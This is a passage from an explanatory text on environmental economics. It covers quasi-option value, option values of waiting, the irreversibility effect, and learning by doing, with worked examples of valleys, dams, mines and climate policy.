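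Discounting can reverse the decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Acting now has an NPV of 1. A firm that waits one period learns the payoff before spending anything, but must discount both cost and payoff by a factor β, the present value of 1 due one period from now. If the firm learned nothing in that period, waiting would be worth β, which is the SOV. Because it does learn the payoff, it will invest only if the payoff is 4, so waiting is worth half of 3β, or 1.5β. QOV is the difference, 0.5β.

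Waiting is therefore better only if 1.5β exceeds 1, or β exceeds 2/3. If β is 0.9, QOV and SOV add up to 1.35 and the firm should wait. If β is 0.6, they add up to 0.9 and it should invest at once, although QOV is still 0.3. When Traeger sets the higher payoff at 2 instead of 4, NPV and SOV are both zero and the firm should wait at any positive β. Raising that payoff from 2 to 4 makes waiting less attractive here because waiting postpones the payoff.

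The same method applies to the electricity authority's decision about its dam. The dam had an NPV of $10 million, so the usual rule favoured building. Suppose the authority will find out in ten years whether the wild valley is worth $160 million or $20 million, and that nothing else changes. At 9 per cent, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 42 cents today. Building in ten years without having learned anything would be worth $4.2 million today, which is the SOV. If the authority learns first, it will build only if the valley is worth $20 million, for a net gain of $80 million. The chance of this is one half, so the expected gain is $40 million, which is worth $16.9 million today. QOV is the difference between this and the SOV, or $12.7 million. QOV and SOV together exceed the $10 million from building now, so the authority should wait. It should build at once only if it would take more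 than about sixteen years to learn the valley's value.

### Choosing a measure

Traeger recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for a simple yes-or-no decision. The decision maker should wait if it is positive and use the ordinary NPV rule if it is zero. Traeger prefers QOV together with SOV when the decision maker also wants to understand the trade-off, because they distinguish the gain due to learning from the gain that would remain without it.

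*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) argues that QOV has "only limited use" in applied work. In financial terms, the Dixit-Pindyck value is the amount by which an option's price exceeds what the holder would get by using it at once, which traders routinely calculate. QOV corresponds to the smaller of the values of a right to buy and a right to sell, a more exotic quantity. Adding SOV to QOV gives the value of an ordinary right to buy on a fixed date, so according to the paper there is no reason to start with QOV.

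The paper illustrates this with the widget factory, but doubles all the amounts. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then $173 and QOV is $227. The second figure comes from a reversed investment, in which the firm receives $1,600 next year and then hands over a widget every year. According to the paper, this exercise is often pointless. But the $227 also has a more natural meaning. A firm already committed to building next year would lose $500 if the price fell. A one-half chance of that loss, discounted for a year, is $227, so QOV is again the expected loss that the firm avoids by learning the price before it decides.

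Another complaint is that QOV does not respond to the current benefits of acting. This is true, as the 20 in every row of the last table shows, but it causes a mistake only if someone uses QOV alone as a decision rule, because current benefits enter the comparison through NPV. The objection about timing is harder to answer, because QOV requires a fixed date for the later choice, whereas many environmental decisions have no deadline and people learn about them gradually. McDonald and Siegel's model suits those cases better, provided that a steady random process reasonably describes how the project's value changes.

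The measures also apply to different decisions. The value of information is the most a planner should pay for a study while development is still possible today. If a court or a law has already ruled out development for now, the most the planner should pay for the study is QOV. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the most a firm with an expiring permit should pay to extend it, if the firm will learn more during the extension.

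QOV also measures how much of the case for waiting depends on news arriving. In the valley, learning accounts for 20 of the 24 in favor of waiting. If the planner's study lost its funding and no other news was on the way, only the SOV of 4 would favor waiting, against an NPV of 14, so the planner should develop at once.

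## When does expecting to learn not favour preservation?

Expecting to learn always favours preservation when the planner must develop everything or nothing, as in the valley. But many irreversible decisions are about how much to do, such as how many hectares a forestry agency clears or how much carbon dioxide a country emits. In some of these cases, a planner who expects better information should develop more now. The information is still worth having, but it gives the planner a reason to hold back only if it is worth more to someone who has developed less.

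### Choosing how many hectares to develop

Suppose a planner can develop any part of a 100-hectare valley. The planner can develop more land later but cannot restore any. Each period has an ideal developed area. When the developed area is below the ideal, developing another hectare adds about $1,000 for each hectare of shortfall, so at 10 hectares short it adds about $10,000. Above the ideal, another hectare loses value at the same rate. The ideal today is 50 hectares. Later it will be 20 hectares if visitors turn out to value the wild valley highly and 80 if they don't, with equal chances.

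A planner who will learn nothing develops 50 hectares, which is both today's ideal and the average of the two possible later ideals. A planner who will learn the truth develops only 40. The fortieth hectare adds about $10,000 today. If the later ideal is 80, the planner will want that hectare developed anyway, so developing it early does no harm. If the later ideal is 20, the planner will have developed 20 hectares too many, and the last of them will cost about $20,000. This has a one-half chance of happening, so the expected loss is about $10,000, which equals today's gain, and the planner stops at 40.

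Arrow and Fisher's conclusion therefore holds in this valley, even though the planner can choose any area and each hectare adds less than the one before. It holds because today's development affects later benefits only by setting a minimum for the area developed later. Mäler proves the conclusion for all problems of this kind. It can fail when today's choice also affects later benefits directly.

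### What "more informative" and "more flexible" mean

So far the planner has learned either everything or nothing. When two sources of news are both imperfect, theorists call one more informative if every decision maker would do at least as well with it as with the other, whatever their aims and options. David Blackwell showed in 1951 that this is true exactly when adding noise to the better source can reproduce the worse one. For example, the report on the earlier valley was right four times in five. Reversing one such report in six, at random, would produce a report that was right seven times in ten.

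A more informative source also spreads beliefs further apart. The planner of that valley began with a probability of 0.4 that it was worth $100 million. The better report moves this to 0.73 or 0.14, and the worse one to 0.61 or 0.22. Both pairs average 0.4 when weighted by how likely each result is, because nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Jones and Ostroy, who studied flexibility in 1984, preferred to call this greater variability of beliefs.

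In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) compares two definitions of flexibility. Freixas and Laffont (1984) called a choice more flexible if it leaves open every later option that the alternative does, and perhaps others. Jones and Ostroy allowed for changes that are possible but expensive, and called a position more flexible if, for any given sum and in any circumstances, the decision maker can reach at least as many other positions from it as from the alternative. By either definition, developing 40 hectares is more flexible than developing 50.

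The irreversibility effect is then the claim that a more informative source of news makes a more flexible choice optimal today.

### Epstein's condition

Epstein published the main theorem in 1980. Suppose the planner has developed an area x and the news has led to beliefs π. The best expected result still available is

J(x, π) = max over y of Σ πᵢ U(x, y, zᵢ)

Here y is the later choice, zᵢ is one of the possible states of the world, πᵢ is its probability after the news, and U is the payoff. The theorem is about the slope of J, which is the change in J when the planner develops one more hectare at the start. Better information reduces initial development if this slope is a concave function of the probabilities πᵢ, and increases it if the slope is convex. If the slope is neither, the theorem does not determine the direction of the effect.

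A function is concave when spreading out its inputs lowers its average value. In the 100-hectare valley, a planner who still thinks both later ideals equally likely will aim for 50 hectares, so having already developed the fortieth doesn't affect later benefits. If the planner has learned the truth, having developed it makes no difference in one case and costs $20,000 in the other, an average loss of $10,000. Learning spreads out the planner's beliefs, which lowers the average slope of later benefits at the fortieth hectare from zero to minus $10,000. The planner therefore develops less.

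Freixas and Laffont showed that expecting to learn favours preservation if the news becomes more valuable as the planner keeps more options open. According to Narain and colleagues, this is guaranteed when today's choice only limits later choices and the total expected benefit, plotted against today's choice, has a single peak. In Freixas and Laffont's counterexample, a resource's later benefits may rise and fall in waves as people use more of it. A planner without news would use everything that was left. Leaving a little more can put that planner at the top of a wave, where news would add nothing. Narain and colleagues reasonably regard this as an odd case, since most plausible benefits do not come in waves.

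Jones and Ostroy treat the payoff from being in a position separately from the cost of moving to another. Flexibility usually costs something, such as the income a planner gives up by developing less. Graham-Tomasi explains that expecting to learn favours preservation only if flexibility adds more to the value of the new information than it costs.

### Quasi-option value as a tax

Graham-Tomasi argues that when the planner can choose to develop any amount of land, quasi-option value (QOV) is best defined as the tax on each unit of development that would correct a planner who ignores future information. The tax equals the value of one more undeveloped hectare with the better information minus its value without it.

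In the 100-hectare valley, the tax is $10,000 per hectare. A planner who ignored the news but had to pay this tax would develop 40 hectares, because a forty-first would add less than $10,000 today. The tax is how much the value of the news falls when the planner develops one more hectare. That value is $450,000 for the whole valley if the planner has developed nothing. Unlike that value, the tax can be negative, making it a subsidy, in problems where better information calls for more development.

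The tax can also be zero, even when the planner is very uncertain. In the table, the two later ideals change and today's stays at 50.

| Possible later ideals | Area developed now, without learning | Area developed now, with learning | Tax per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 80 hectares | 50 | 40 | $10,000 |
| 60 or 100 hectares | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 or 20 hectares | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the later ideal will be either 60 or 100 hectares, the planner will want more development whatever the news, so will never regret the first 50 hectares. If it will be either 0 or 20, the planner will regret some of the development in both cases and be unable to undo it, but has already allowed for that regret by developing only 30 hectares. Expecting news affects today's decision only if some of the possible news would make the planner wish to undo development and some would not.

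Graham-Tomasi proves that the tax is never negative in models of mining and of harvesting a renewable resource over many periods, provided that each unit adds less than the one before. Those models assume that the planner knows how the resource itself will respond, so they do not cover a fish stock that might collapse below some unknown size.

A government charging such a tax would often need less than the full QOV. Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish QOV from the smallest tax that corrects the decision. In the all-or-nothing valley, QOV was 20, but a planner who ignored learning preferred developing now by only 10, so any charge above 10 would have been enough. Where it is right to develop at once, a charge equal to QOV would cost the developer money without changing the decision.

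### When today's choice changes later benefits

Epstein's own counterexample is about saving, which is the flexible choice because people can spend their savings later but cannot save money they have already spent. Suppose someone has $100,000 to live on for three periods. Money saved in the first period keeps its value. Money saved in the second is equally likely to be multiplied by 4 or by 1/4. Should this person save more in the first period if they will learn that return before the second begins?

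Whether expecting to learn makes the person save more depends on how readily they accept uneven spending over time in return for more in total. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is higher for people who mind the unevenness less. With an elasticity of 2, the person saves about $71,900 in the first period if they will learn nothing and $73,800 if they will learn the return. With an elasticity of 1/2, they save about $71,100 without learning and $70,300 with it. With an elasticity of 1, they save the same amount either way.

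In every case the news helps them divide their savings between the last two periods. Someone with a high elasticity saves more to take full advantage of a good return. Someone with a low elasticity wants steady spending, so they use part of the expected gain to spend more now. In this second case, the more informed person chooses the less flexible option.

Narain and colleagues nevertheless argue that the irreversibility effect holds widely. They consider the saving problem a special case, because analysts usually add up an investment's discounted benefits without asking whether those benefits arrive evenly. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise concludes that the effect is more general than most economists recognize, but that it fails when the elasticity is low.

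Another of their arguments, a reply to Epstein, is less convincing. Epstein had described a firm that must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they cannot. Epstein took this as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that flexibility should mean the range of output the firm can still produce. A firm with little machinery has the wider range when workers can easily replace machines, and a firm with a lot of machinery has it otherwise. On this definition, the prospect of learning always leads the firm to choose more flexibility. But the effect then loses the practical appeal of the 1974 result, because people can't use it to decide whether to invest more or less until they have worked out which choice is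 more flexible.

They also dispute whether some of the published conditions are necessary or only sufficient. Epstein's condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every possible improvement in information. If it fails, a planner who expects one specific study may still be right to hold back.

### Risk aversion and prudence

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) applied this theory to the precautionary principle in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and his coauthors asked whether expecting better science should make a society more careful today.

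In Gollier and colleagues' model, people consume a free product that may be toxic. Part of what they consume in the first period remains in their bodies or in the environment, and the damage depends on that remainder plus what they consume in the second period. Before choosing how much to consume in the second period, they learn more about how toxic the product is. The model compares two societies that face the same risk, one of which has better experts. At first it leaves out irreversibility by letting people remove any amount of the product later.

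Better experts affect current consumption in two opposite ways. By helping people choose their later consumption well, they make people better off on average and less worried about the future, which encourages them to consume more now. But people who follow the experts also react more strongly to good and bad news, so their later consumption varies more, which encourages them to consume less now.

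The balance depends on the function v that relates consumption to satisfaction. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that better information reduces early consumption only if P is at least 2A. This condition is also sufficient when the risk is small or the damage can take only two values.

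A standard family of functions is v = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ measures relative risk aversion. This gives A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so P is at least 2A only if γ is 1 or less. Zeckhauser's households, whose satisfaction rose with the logarithm of their wealth, have γ = 1, exactly on the boundary. Offered an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, they would accept about $70,700 for certain instead. Someone with γ = 2 would accept about $66,700. This seemingly small difference is enough to reverse the effect of learning. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so we cannot tell from the evidence on attitudes to risk which way the effect goes.

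They then add irreversibility by no longer letting people remove any of the product. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information reduces first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without irreversibility, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ = 1, learning has no effect until the information is good enough that people might want to remove some of the product and cannot. Beyond that point, they consume less. With γ = 2, irreversibility still favours caution, but the other effects of learning can outweigh it, so a slight improvement in information reduces consumption over part of the range and increases it over another.

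Risk aversion may not be what causes the reversal, because in these standard functions γ also determines the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/γ. Requiring γ to be below 1 is therefore the same as requiring the elasticity to be above 1, as in the saving problem. Narain and colleagues simulated the saving problem with risk aversion and the elasticity allowed to vary separately. Learning reduced saving only when the elasticity was low, whether or not risk aversion was high. This suggests that reluctance to accept uneven consumption over time causes the reversal in that problem, but it does not show that the same is true of the toxic product.

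### Two irreversible losses in climate policy

In climate policy, both delay and action can be irreversible. Carbon dioxide emitted during a delay stays in the atmosphere for a long time, but a country that replaces its coal-fired power stations cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be harmless.

Suppose a country can spend $36 billion on equipment that will stop its emissions for two periods. There is a 0.4 probability that each period's emissions will do $50 billion of lasting damage, and otherwise they will do none, so the expected damage is $20 billion per period. Nobody can remove the gas once it is emitted, and the equipment has no resale value. If the country will learn nothing, it should buy the equipment now, because never buying it would cost $40 billion in expected damage.

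Now suppose the country will learn after the first period whether the emissions are harmful. If it waits, it expects $20 billion of damage from the first period and will buy the equipment only if it is needed. The expected cost is 20 + 0.4 × 36, or $34.4 billion, so the country should wait. The prospect of learning leads it to emit more, even though it cannot reverse the emissions.

Each choice becomes more attractive if the loss it risks is easier to reverse. If the country could resell unneeded equipment for $18 billion after the first period, buying now would cost 36 − 0.6 × 18, or $25.2 billion, and it should buy at once. If it could remove harmful gas for $10 billion, waiting would cost 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 36, or $18.4 billion, and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

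A government that expects to learn may want to emit less, to avoid damage it cannot undo, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid wasting the money. Kolstad (1996) analysed this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. In Kolstad's model, as Gollier and colleagues describe it, a country that starts controlling a certain quantity of emissions must control at least as much in the next period, which makes early precaution suboptimal. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) examined greenhouse gases in a model of economic growth and found that their accumulation had no significant effect.

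Learning can favour lower abatement even without sunk equipment. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the simplest model of warming satisfies neither Epstein's condition for less initial development nor his condition for more. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, a country should cut emissions less today if it might later get better information about the damage.

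Gollier and colleagues suggest that irreversibility may matter so little here because, in such models, it means only that a country's emissions cannot fall below zero. That limit affects today's decision only if the country might later want negative emissions, which they thought unlikely. A country that gets bad news can usually cut its emissions further. The conclusion would be weaker if the gas already in the air might trigger a catastrophe that later cuts could not prevent.

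Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, included both losses, the sunk cost of a policy and irreversible environmental damage, in a model where a government can adopt the policy at any time. The investment rule from McDonald and Siegel's model gives a rough idea of the trade-off, if we treat the policy as a project whose value is the damage it would prevent. With the same interest rate and volatility as in Pindyck's main case for the factory, that value must reach twice the policy's cost before the government should adopt the policy if each year of delay permanently loses 4 per cent of the value, but only 1.4 times the cost if each year loses 8 per cent. Faster irreversible damage is therefore a reason to act sooner, although the sunk cost still justifies a stricter test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

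*Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes the decision using an environmental threshold and an economic one. Sims adds that political inflexibility can make a policy hard to reverse even when little of the money is sunk, and that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one.

Sunstein's general objection is that precaution can itself be irreversible. A rule against irreversible losses doesn't help a government that will suffer one whatever it does. The objection applies wherever delay does lasting harm, for instance if people die while a government holds back an AI system that could have saved them. It defeats the simple rule but not the method behind QOV, because the country in the example above can put both losses into the same calculation and compare $36 billion with $34.4 billion. The comparison is harder when one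 of the losses is a species or a human life, because people may reject any price for it, but it is still necessary even if one of the losses is irreversible.

### Changes that people can partly undo

Many changes are partly reversible. Cheaper restoration simply weakens the case for waiting when the planner must develop the whole valley or none of it. If the planner can choose how much to develop, however, the possibility of restoration can make expecting to learn a reason to develop more now. Mäler examined a model with a constant restoration cost per unit and found no general answer to whether better information calls for less development.

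Suppose the ideal amount of development in the 100-hectare valley is still 50 hectares today, but will later be either 0 or 60, with equal chances. A planner who will learn nothing develops 40 hectares. A planner who will learn which it will be develops only about 33 if nobody can restore the land, but 44 if restoration costs $12,000 per hectare. If the later ideal turns out to be 0, the last hectare developed can cost this planner at most $12,000, because the planner can restore it. Developing it early therefore has an expected later cost of $6,000, and the planner keeps developing until another hectare would add less than $6,000 today. The planner who will learn nothing could also restore land, but will never know when it is worthwhile.

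Sometimes the planner doesn't know whether a change is reversible. Mäler shows that the best initial development then lies between the best amount for a change known to be reversible and the best amount for one known to be irreversible. In the original 100-hectare example, with later ideals of 20 or 80, a planner who will learn which ideal is right should develop 50 hectares if restoration will be free and 40 if it will be impossible. If free and impossible restoration are equally likely, the planner should develop 44, and less if the change is more likely to be permanent.

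### A mine that loses nothing by waiting

In most of these examples waiting had a cost, so a small amount of uncertainty did not justify it. Costello and Kolstad describe a case in which a small amount does. They had in mind the proposed Pebble Mine in Alaska, where a rich deposit of copper and gold lies in a region with an important salmon fishery.

A dam that opens ten years late loses ten years of electricity, but ore stays in the ground and its price can rise. According to Hotelling's rule, the price of a mineral minus the cost of extracting it rises at the rate of interest in a competitive market. If it rose more slowly, owners would sell now and invest the money. If it rose faster, they would all hold back. An owner with typical costs therefore earns the same present value whenever they mine. For a small mine that opens in year s, the present value of the profit on each unit is

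P₀ − c + (c − k) / e^(rs)

P₀ is today's price, c is the cost of extraction elsewhere, k is the cost at this mine, including environmental damage, and r is the interest rate. If k equals c, the last term disappears and timing makes no difference.

In a numerical example loosely based on gold, Costello and Kolstad set today's price at $1,234, the cost elsewhere at $100 and the interest rate at 5 per cent. The world's reserves run out after 31 years, and owners learn the environmental cost after ten. Suppose this mine's full cost will be either zero or $200, with equal probability. The average is $100, so a planner who ignores learning expects a profit of $1,134 whether the mine opens today or later. A planner who waits ten years can open the mine immediately if the cost is zero, or delay until year 31 if it is $200. This raises the expected profit to about $1,154. Waiting costs nothing, so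 even a much smaller gain would justify it.

Costello and Kolstad conclude that any uncertainty about the environmental cost makes it optimal to delay, but this holds only if the mine's expected cost is at least as high as the cost elsewhere. If it is lower, delay gives up some profit, which the planner has to weigh against the value of learning the environmental cost. In this example, if that cost could be either zero or $180, waiting is still better, yielding about $1,156 compared with $1,144 for mining at once. If it could be either zero or $120, the planner should mine at once, which yields $1,174 compared with about $1,162 for waiting.

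The result also depends on Hotelling's rule. If the mineral's price rises more slowly than the rule predicts, waiting has a cost. The model also assumes that owners will learn the environmental cost after ten years even if nobody has mined anything.

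## What if information comes only from acting?

Every example so far has assumed learning by waiting, in which information arrives over time whatever anyone does now. But some facts can be learned only by acting, which is called learning by doing. A company that wants to know whether there is oil under a wilderness has to drill, so it will never find out if it waits for the answer before drilling.

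### The objection

Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, independently pointed out that development may produce the information the planner meant to wait for. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, summarize their shared conclusion that if people can learn the effects of using up a natural resource only by using some of it, they should use at least a small part now.

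In the two-period valley, waiting was worth $70 million only because the planner would learn the valley's value before the second choice. If only development can reveal that value, a planner who leaves the whole valley alone learns nothing, and waiting is worth $50 million. The quasi-option value (QOV) of leaving the whole valley alone is then zero. A planner who still subtracted $20 million from the value of development for the lost chance to learn would value it at $40 million instead of $60 million, and would lose $10 million by choosing to wait.

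Freeman assumed an extreme form of learning by doing, in which information comes only from developing the land, and developing any part of it, however small, reveals everything. In his model it is never right to preserve the whole site, because a tiny development provides all the information at almost no cost.

### Fisher and Hanemann's reply

In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) first addressed Freeman's separate claim that QOV could be negative even when information arrives with time. They replied that he had confused QOV, which cannot be negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can. But they accepted his remark that QOV is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately". An analyst who sets up the whole decision correctly has already accounted for it.

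They then turned to learning by doing, which they call dependent learning. They admit that finding things out usually takes money and effort. But this alone does not damage the theory, because a planner can treat a study like any other purchase and commission it only if the information is worth more than it costs. The 1974 result still holds as long as the planner can get the information without developing.

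Fisher and Hanemann concede that if development is the only source of information, this "strengthens the case for some development", and they see no need to prove it with algebra. They think the practical importance of this point depends on two factual questions: whether people can get the information any other way, and how much they must develop to get it.

On the first question, they accept that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether the rock holds oil in commercial quantities. But that uncertainty is about what development will earn, whereas most of the decisions to which economists had applied QOV involved uncertainty about the environmental costs of development or the benefits of preservation. Research can usually settle those questions without any development, as it can for the uses of a wild plant. A proposal to develop the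 land may prompt the research, but the research still provides the information.

This answer is more convincing for the benefits of preservation than for the costs of development. A biologist can test plants from an intact forest, but cannot observe how its animals respond to a road that nobody has built. Graham-Tomasi agrees that having to develop a wilderness to explore it for oil undermines the standard result, but adds that people often learn more by conserving, which strengthens the result. For instance, nobody can keep studying a forest after it is gone. He also thinks the models should let the planner choose how much research to pay for, instead of taking the amount learned as given.

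The second question is how much development is needed to get the information. Freeman assumed that developing the first hectare reveals everything. If benefits are also linear, the planner should develop either the whole site or as little as possible. Fisher and Hanemann defined a QOV for this smallest feasible development as the gain from being able to use what it reveals when deciding what to do with the rest of the site. Like the original QOV, it can never be negative. If each further hectare reveals something more, but less than the one before, the best amount to develop may lie between the two extremes.

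The reply no longer supports leaving the whole site alone, but it keeps the stricter test for developing all of it. In the valley, a very small development that revealed the truth would be worth almost 70, while complete development would be worth 50 plus its first-period benefit. The planner should therefore develop everything only if that benefit exceeds 20, as in the original model. In the 1987 journal version of the article, Fisher and Hanemann called the finding that QOV is positive "surprisingly robust". That is fair if QOV is now understood as the advantage of learning from a small development.

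### Four sources of information

The argument between Freeman and his critics is easier to settle if we separate four ways the planner might learn the valley's value before the second period.

| How the planner can learn the valley's value | Best plan now | Expected value, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes known with time | Wait | 70 |
| Research that leaves the valley intact | Do the research and wait | 70, less the cost of the research |
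| Developing a tenth of the valley | Develop a tenth | 69 |
| Developing the whole valley | Develop everything | 60 |

If the planner cannot run a trial, the research is worthwhile at any cost below 10, as before. A trial on a tenth of the valley is worth 69, so a planner who can run one should pay at most 1 for research that reveals the same thing.

### A trial on a tenth of the valley

A trial on a tenth of the valley earns a tenth of what complete development would, or 6. It also reveals whether the valley is worth 100 or 10 when wild. If it is worth 100, the planner keeps the other nine-tenths wild, for 90. If it is worth 10, the planner develops them in the second period, for 45. The trial is therefore worth 6 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 45, or 69. Another way to write this is

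0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 70 = 69

The planner gets the value of immediate development on a tenth of the land and the value of waiting with information on the rest. The total is 69, compared with 60 for developing everything immediately and 50 for waiting without information. If the planner learned nothing from the trial, the same plan would be worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 50, or 51, so the QOV of the trial is 18. This is nine-tenths of the original 20, because the planner can use the information on only nine-tenths of the land.

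These figures assume that the site can be divided and that each part is worth its share of the whole. A planner can often divide farmland or timber, but can't test a dam by flooding a tenth of a valley. A wilderness may lose much more than a tenth of its value when a tenth of it is built on.

The trial is also worthwhile only if it does limited damage to the rest of the valley. Suppose its roads and noise permanently reduce the wild value of the remaining land by a quarter. The planner would then get 67.5 instead of 90 from keeping that land wild, and the trial would be worth 60, the same as complete development. If the damage were any greater, the planner should skip the trial and develop everything.

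Finally, the trial must provide information early enough to affect the second choice. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of revealing the truth in time, it would again be worth 60. Some effects do not show up on a small scale. In Attanasi and Montesano's example, a planner learns little from felling a few trees about whether logging will drive a species to extinction. A planner who saw no harm from such a trial would be wrong to take this as evidence that logging the whole forest is safe.

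Even an informative trial may not be worth the land it uses. Suppose the wild valley is worth 100 with probability 0.95 instead of 0.4. Preserving the whole valley and learning nothing is then worth 95.5, while the trial is worth only 93.75. Freeman's conclusion that one should never preserve everything fails here because the trial has a minimum size. If developing 1 per cent of the valley revealed as much as the larger trial, it would be worth about 97.1 and the planner should do it.

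### When only complete development reveals the truth

If the planner can learn the valley's value only by developing all of it, the information comes too late to affect the decision about that valley. With probability 0.4, the planner will discover after destroying the valley that it was worth 100. Developing is still the best choice because it yields 60, compared with 50 from waiting without learning anything, but the discovery adds nothing to the 60.

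Developing a valley completely may still inform a choice elsewhere. Suppose the planner is responsible for two such valleys, and either both will turn out to be worth 100 or both will turn out to be worth 10. Developing both now is worth 120. Leaving both alone is worth 100, and the planner learns nothing from it. Developing one now, as a trial on half the land, and using the result to decide about the other is worth 60 + 70, or 130.

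The prospect of learning can even justify a development that would be a mistake on its own. If early development lost 5 in the first period, developing a single valley now would be worth 45, while leaving it alone would be worth 50. With two valleys, however, developing one now to learn about the other would be worth 45 from the first and 70 from the second, or 115 in total, compared with 100 for leaving both alone.

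All this depends on how similar the valleys are. Suppose the first-period benefit is again 10, but finding the first valley valuable only makes it more likely that the second is too. The planner should then hold the second valley back only if that discovery would raise the probability that the second is worth 100 from 40 per cent to more than about 72 per cent. Otherwise, developing both at once is better. If the valleys' values are unrelated, the planner learns nothing about the second valley's value by developing the first.

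Separate owners would each prefer the other to develop first. An owner who waits while the neighbour develops now can learn from the result and expects 70, while the neighbour expects 60. If both wait, each expects only 50. Attanasi and Montesano note that in their related earlier work on two competing decision makers, the possibility of testing can benefit even one who preserves everything.

### Attanasi and Montesano's testing value

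In practice, information may come both with time and from development. Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, give the example of a holiday village on unspoilt land. Researchers can interview residents and potential visitors before anyone builds. But a larger village will attract more tourists and show sooner how much people value the land, both developed and unspoilt.

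Attanasi and Montesano define the testing value as the gain from also being able to learn by developing, when some information may arrive anyway. It equals the expected value of the best plan when both sources are available minus the expected value of the best plan when only the outside source is. They had earlier defined the waiting value similarly, as the gain from having the outside source rather than no information. The two values add up to the total value of information.

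In their model, the probability of learning the truth before the second choice is q + λd. Here q is the chance that the news arrives anyway, d is the share of the land developed now, and λ is the extra chance that developing all of it would bring. Applied to the valley, a plan to develop a share d is worth

60d + (1 − d) × [50 + 20(q + λd)]

The first term is the value of the developed land. The second is the value of the remaining land, where each unit is worth 50 without news and up to 20 more with it. Developing more land makes the news more likely but leaves less land on which to use it. The next table sets λ at 0.4 and varies q.

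| Chance of news without a test | Best plan without a test | Share developed when a test is possible | Testing value, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Develop everything | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 40% | Develop everything | 62.5% | 1.125 |
| 50% | Develop or preserve | 50% | 2 |
| 60% | Preserve everything | 37.5% | 1.125 |

In the last row, outside news alone raises the best expected result from 60 to 62, so the waiting value is 2. Adding the test raises the result to 63.125, so the testing value is 1.125. Unlike outside news in this model, the possibility of a test can lead the planner to develop either less land or more. It saves some land from development when the chance of outside news is 20 or 40 per cent, but leads the planner to develop land that would otherwise have stayed wild when the chance is 60 per cent.

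This also explains why the testing value first rises with the chance of outside news and then falls. A planner who would otherwise develop everything would get outside news too late to use it. Testing leaves some land undeveloped, which news from either source may then save. Holding that land back, and therefore testing, becomes more valuable as outside news becomes more likely. But a planner who would otherwise preserve everything can already use outside news on the whole valley. Testing uses up some of the land that such news might have saved, so it becomes less valuable as outside news becomes more likely. In their 2010 version, Attanasi and Montesano claimed that the testing value always rises with the chance of outside news. The 2011 version limits this claim to cases in which testing leads to more preservation.

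The result does not depend entirely on linear benefits. In an example where each further hectare of wild land adds less benefit than the one before, a planner with no source of information preserves nothing at first. With outside news alone, the planner preserves about 33 per cent of the land, and with both sources, about 41 per cent.

Learning by doing can therefore favor less development as well as more. Fisher and Hanemann's concession is correct for a planner who would otherwise leave the site alone. But in the valley, a planner who expects no news develops everything. If the chance of learning equaled the share developed, with no outside news, the same planner would develop only three-quarters, raising the expected value from 60 to 61.25.

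Attanasi and Montesano suggest that developing a small part of a resource now can save a large part of it later, but their linear model does not support this. In that model, the chance of learning rises only in proportion to the area developed, so wherever a test replaces complete development, the best test uses more than half of the land. A small test can save most of a site only if developing the first few hectares reveals much more than developing the rest.

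## How large has the value been in real decisions, and who uses it?

Economists have rarely estimated quasi-option value (QOV) for real decisions, and most of their estimates depend on assumed probabilities. Governments that recognize QOV usually discuss it without putting a number on it.

To estimate QOV for a wild valley, an analyst needs to know what the valley might turn out to be worth, how likely each value is, when the actual value will be learned, and what whoever makes the postponed choice will still be able to do. Each input can change the estimate a great deal. The electricity authority's QOV was $12.7 million when it expected to learn the valley's value in ten years. If learning the value took twenty years, QOV would be $5.4 million. It would be zero if a new law were going to forbid the dam before the authority learned the value, because the authority could do nothing with what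 it learned.

### Pricing a plant before anyone finds it

Fisher and Hanemann arrived at their QOV of $0.328 billion for the Mexican maize habitat by combining a real market with invented odds.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US market for maize | 6.5 billion bushels a year at $2.00 | Simplified from published estimates |
| Lowest price at which farmers would grow any maize | $1.97 a bushel | Follows from the same estimates |
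| The same price if breeding succeeds as well as possible | $1.25 a bushel | Assumed |
| Chance that preservation brings any benefit | 25% | Assumed |
| Largest yearly benefit of developing the land | $7 billion | Assumed |
| Chance that development pays | 90% | Assumed |

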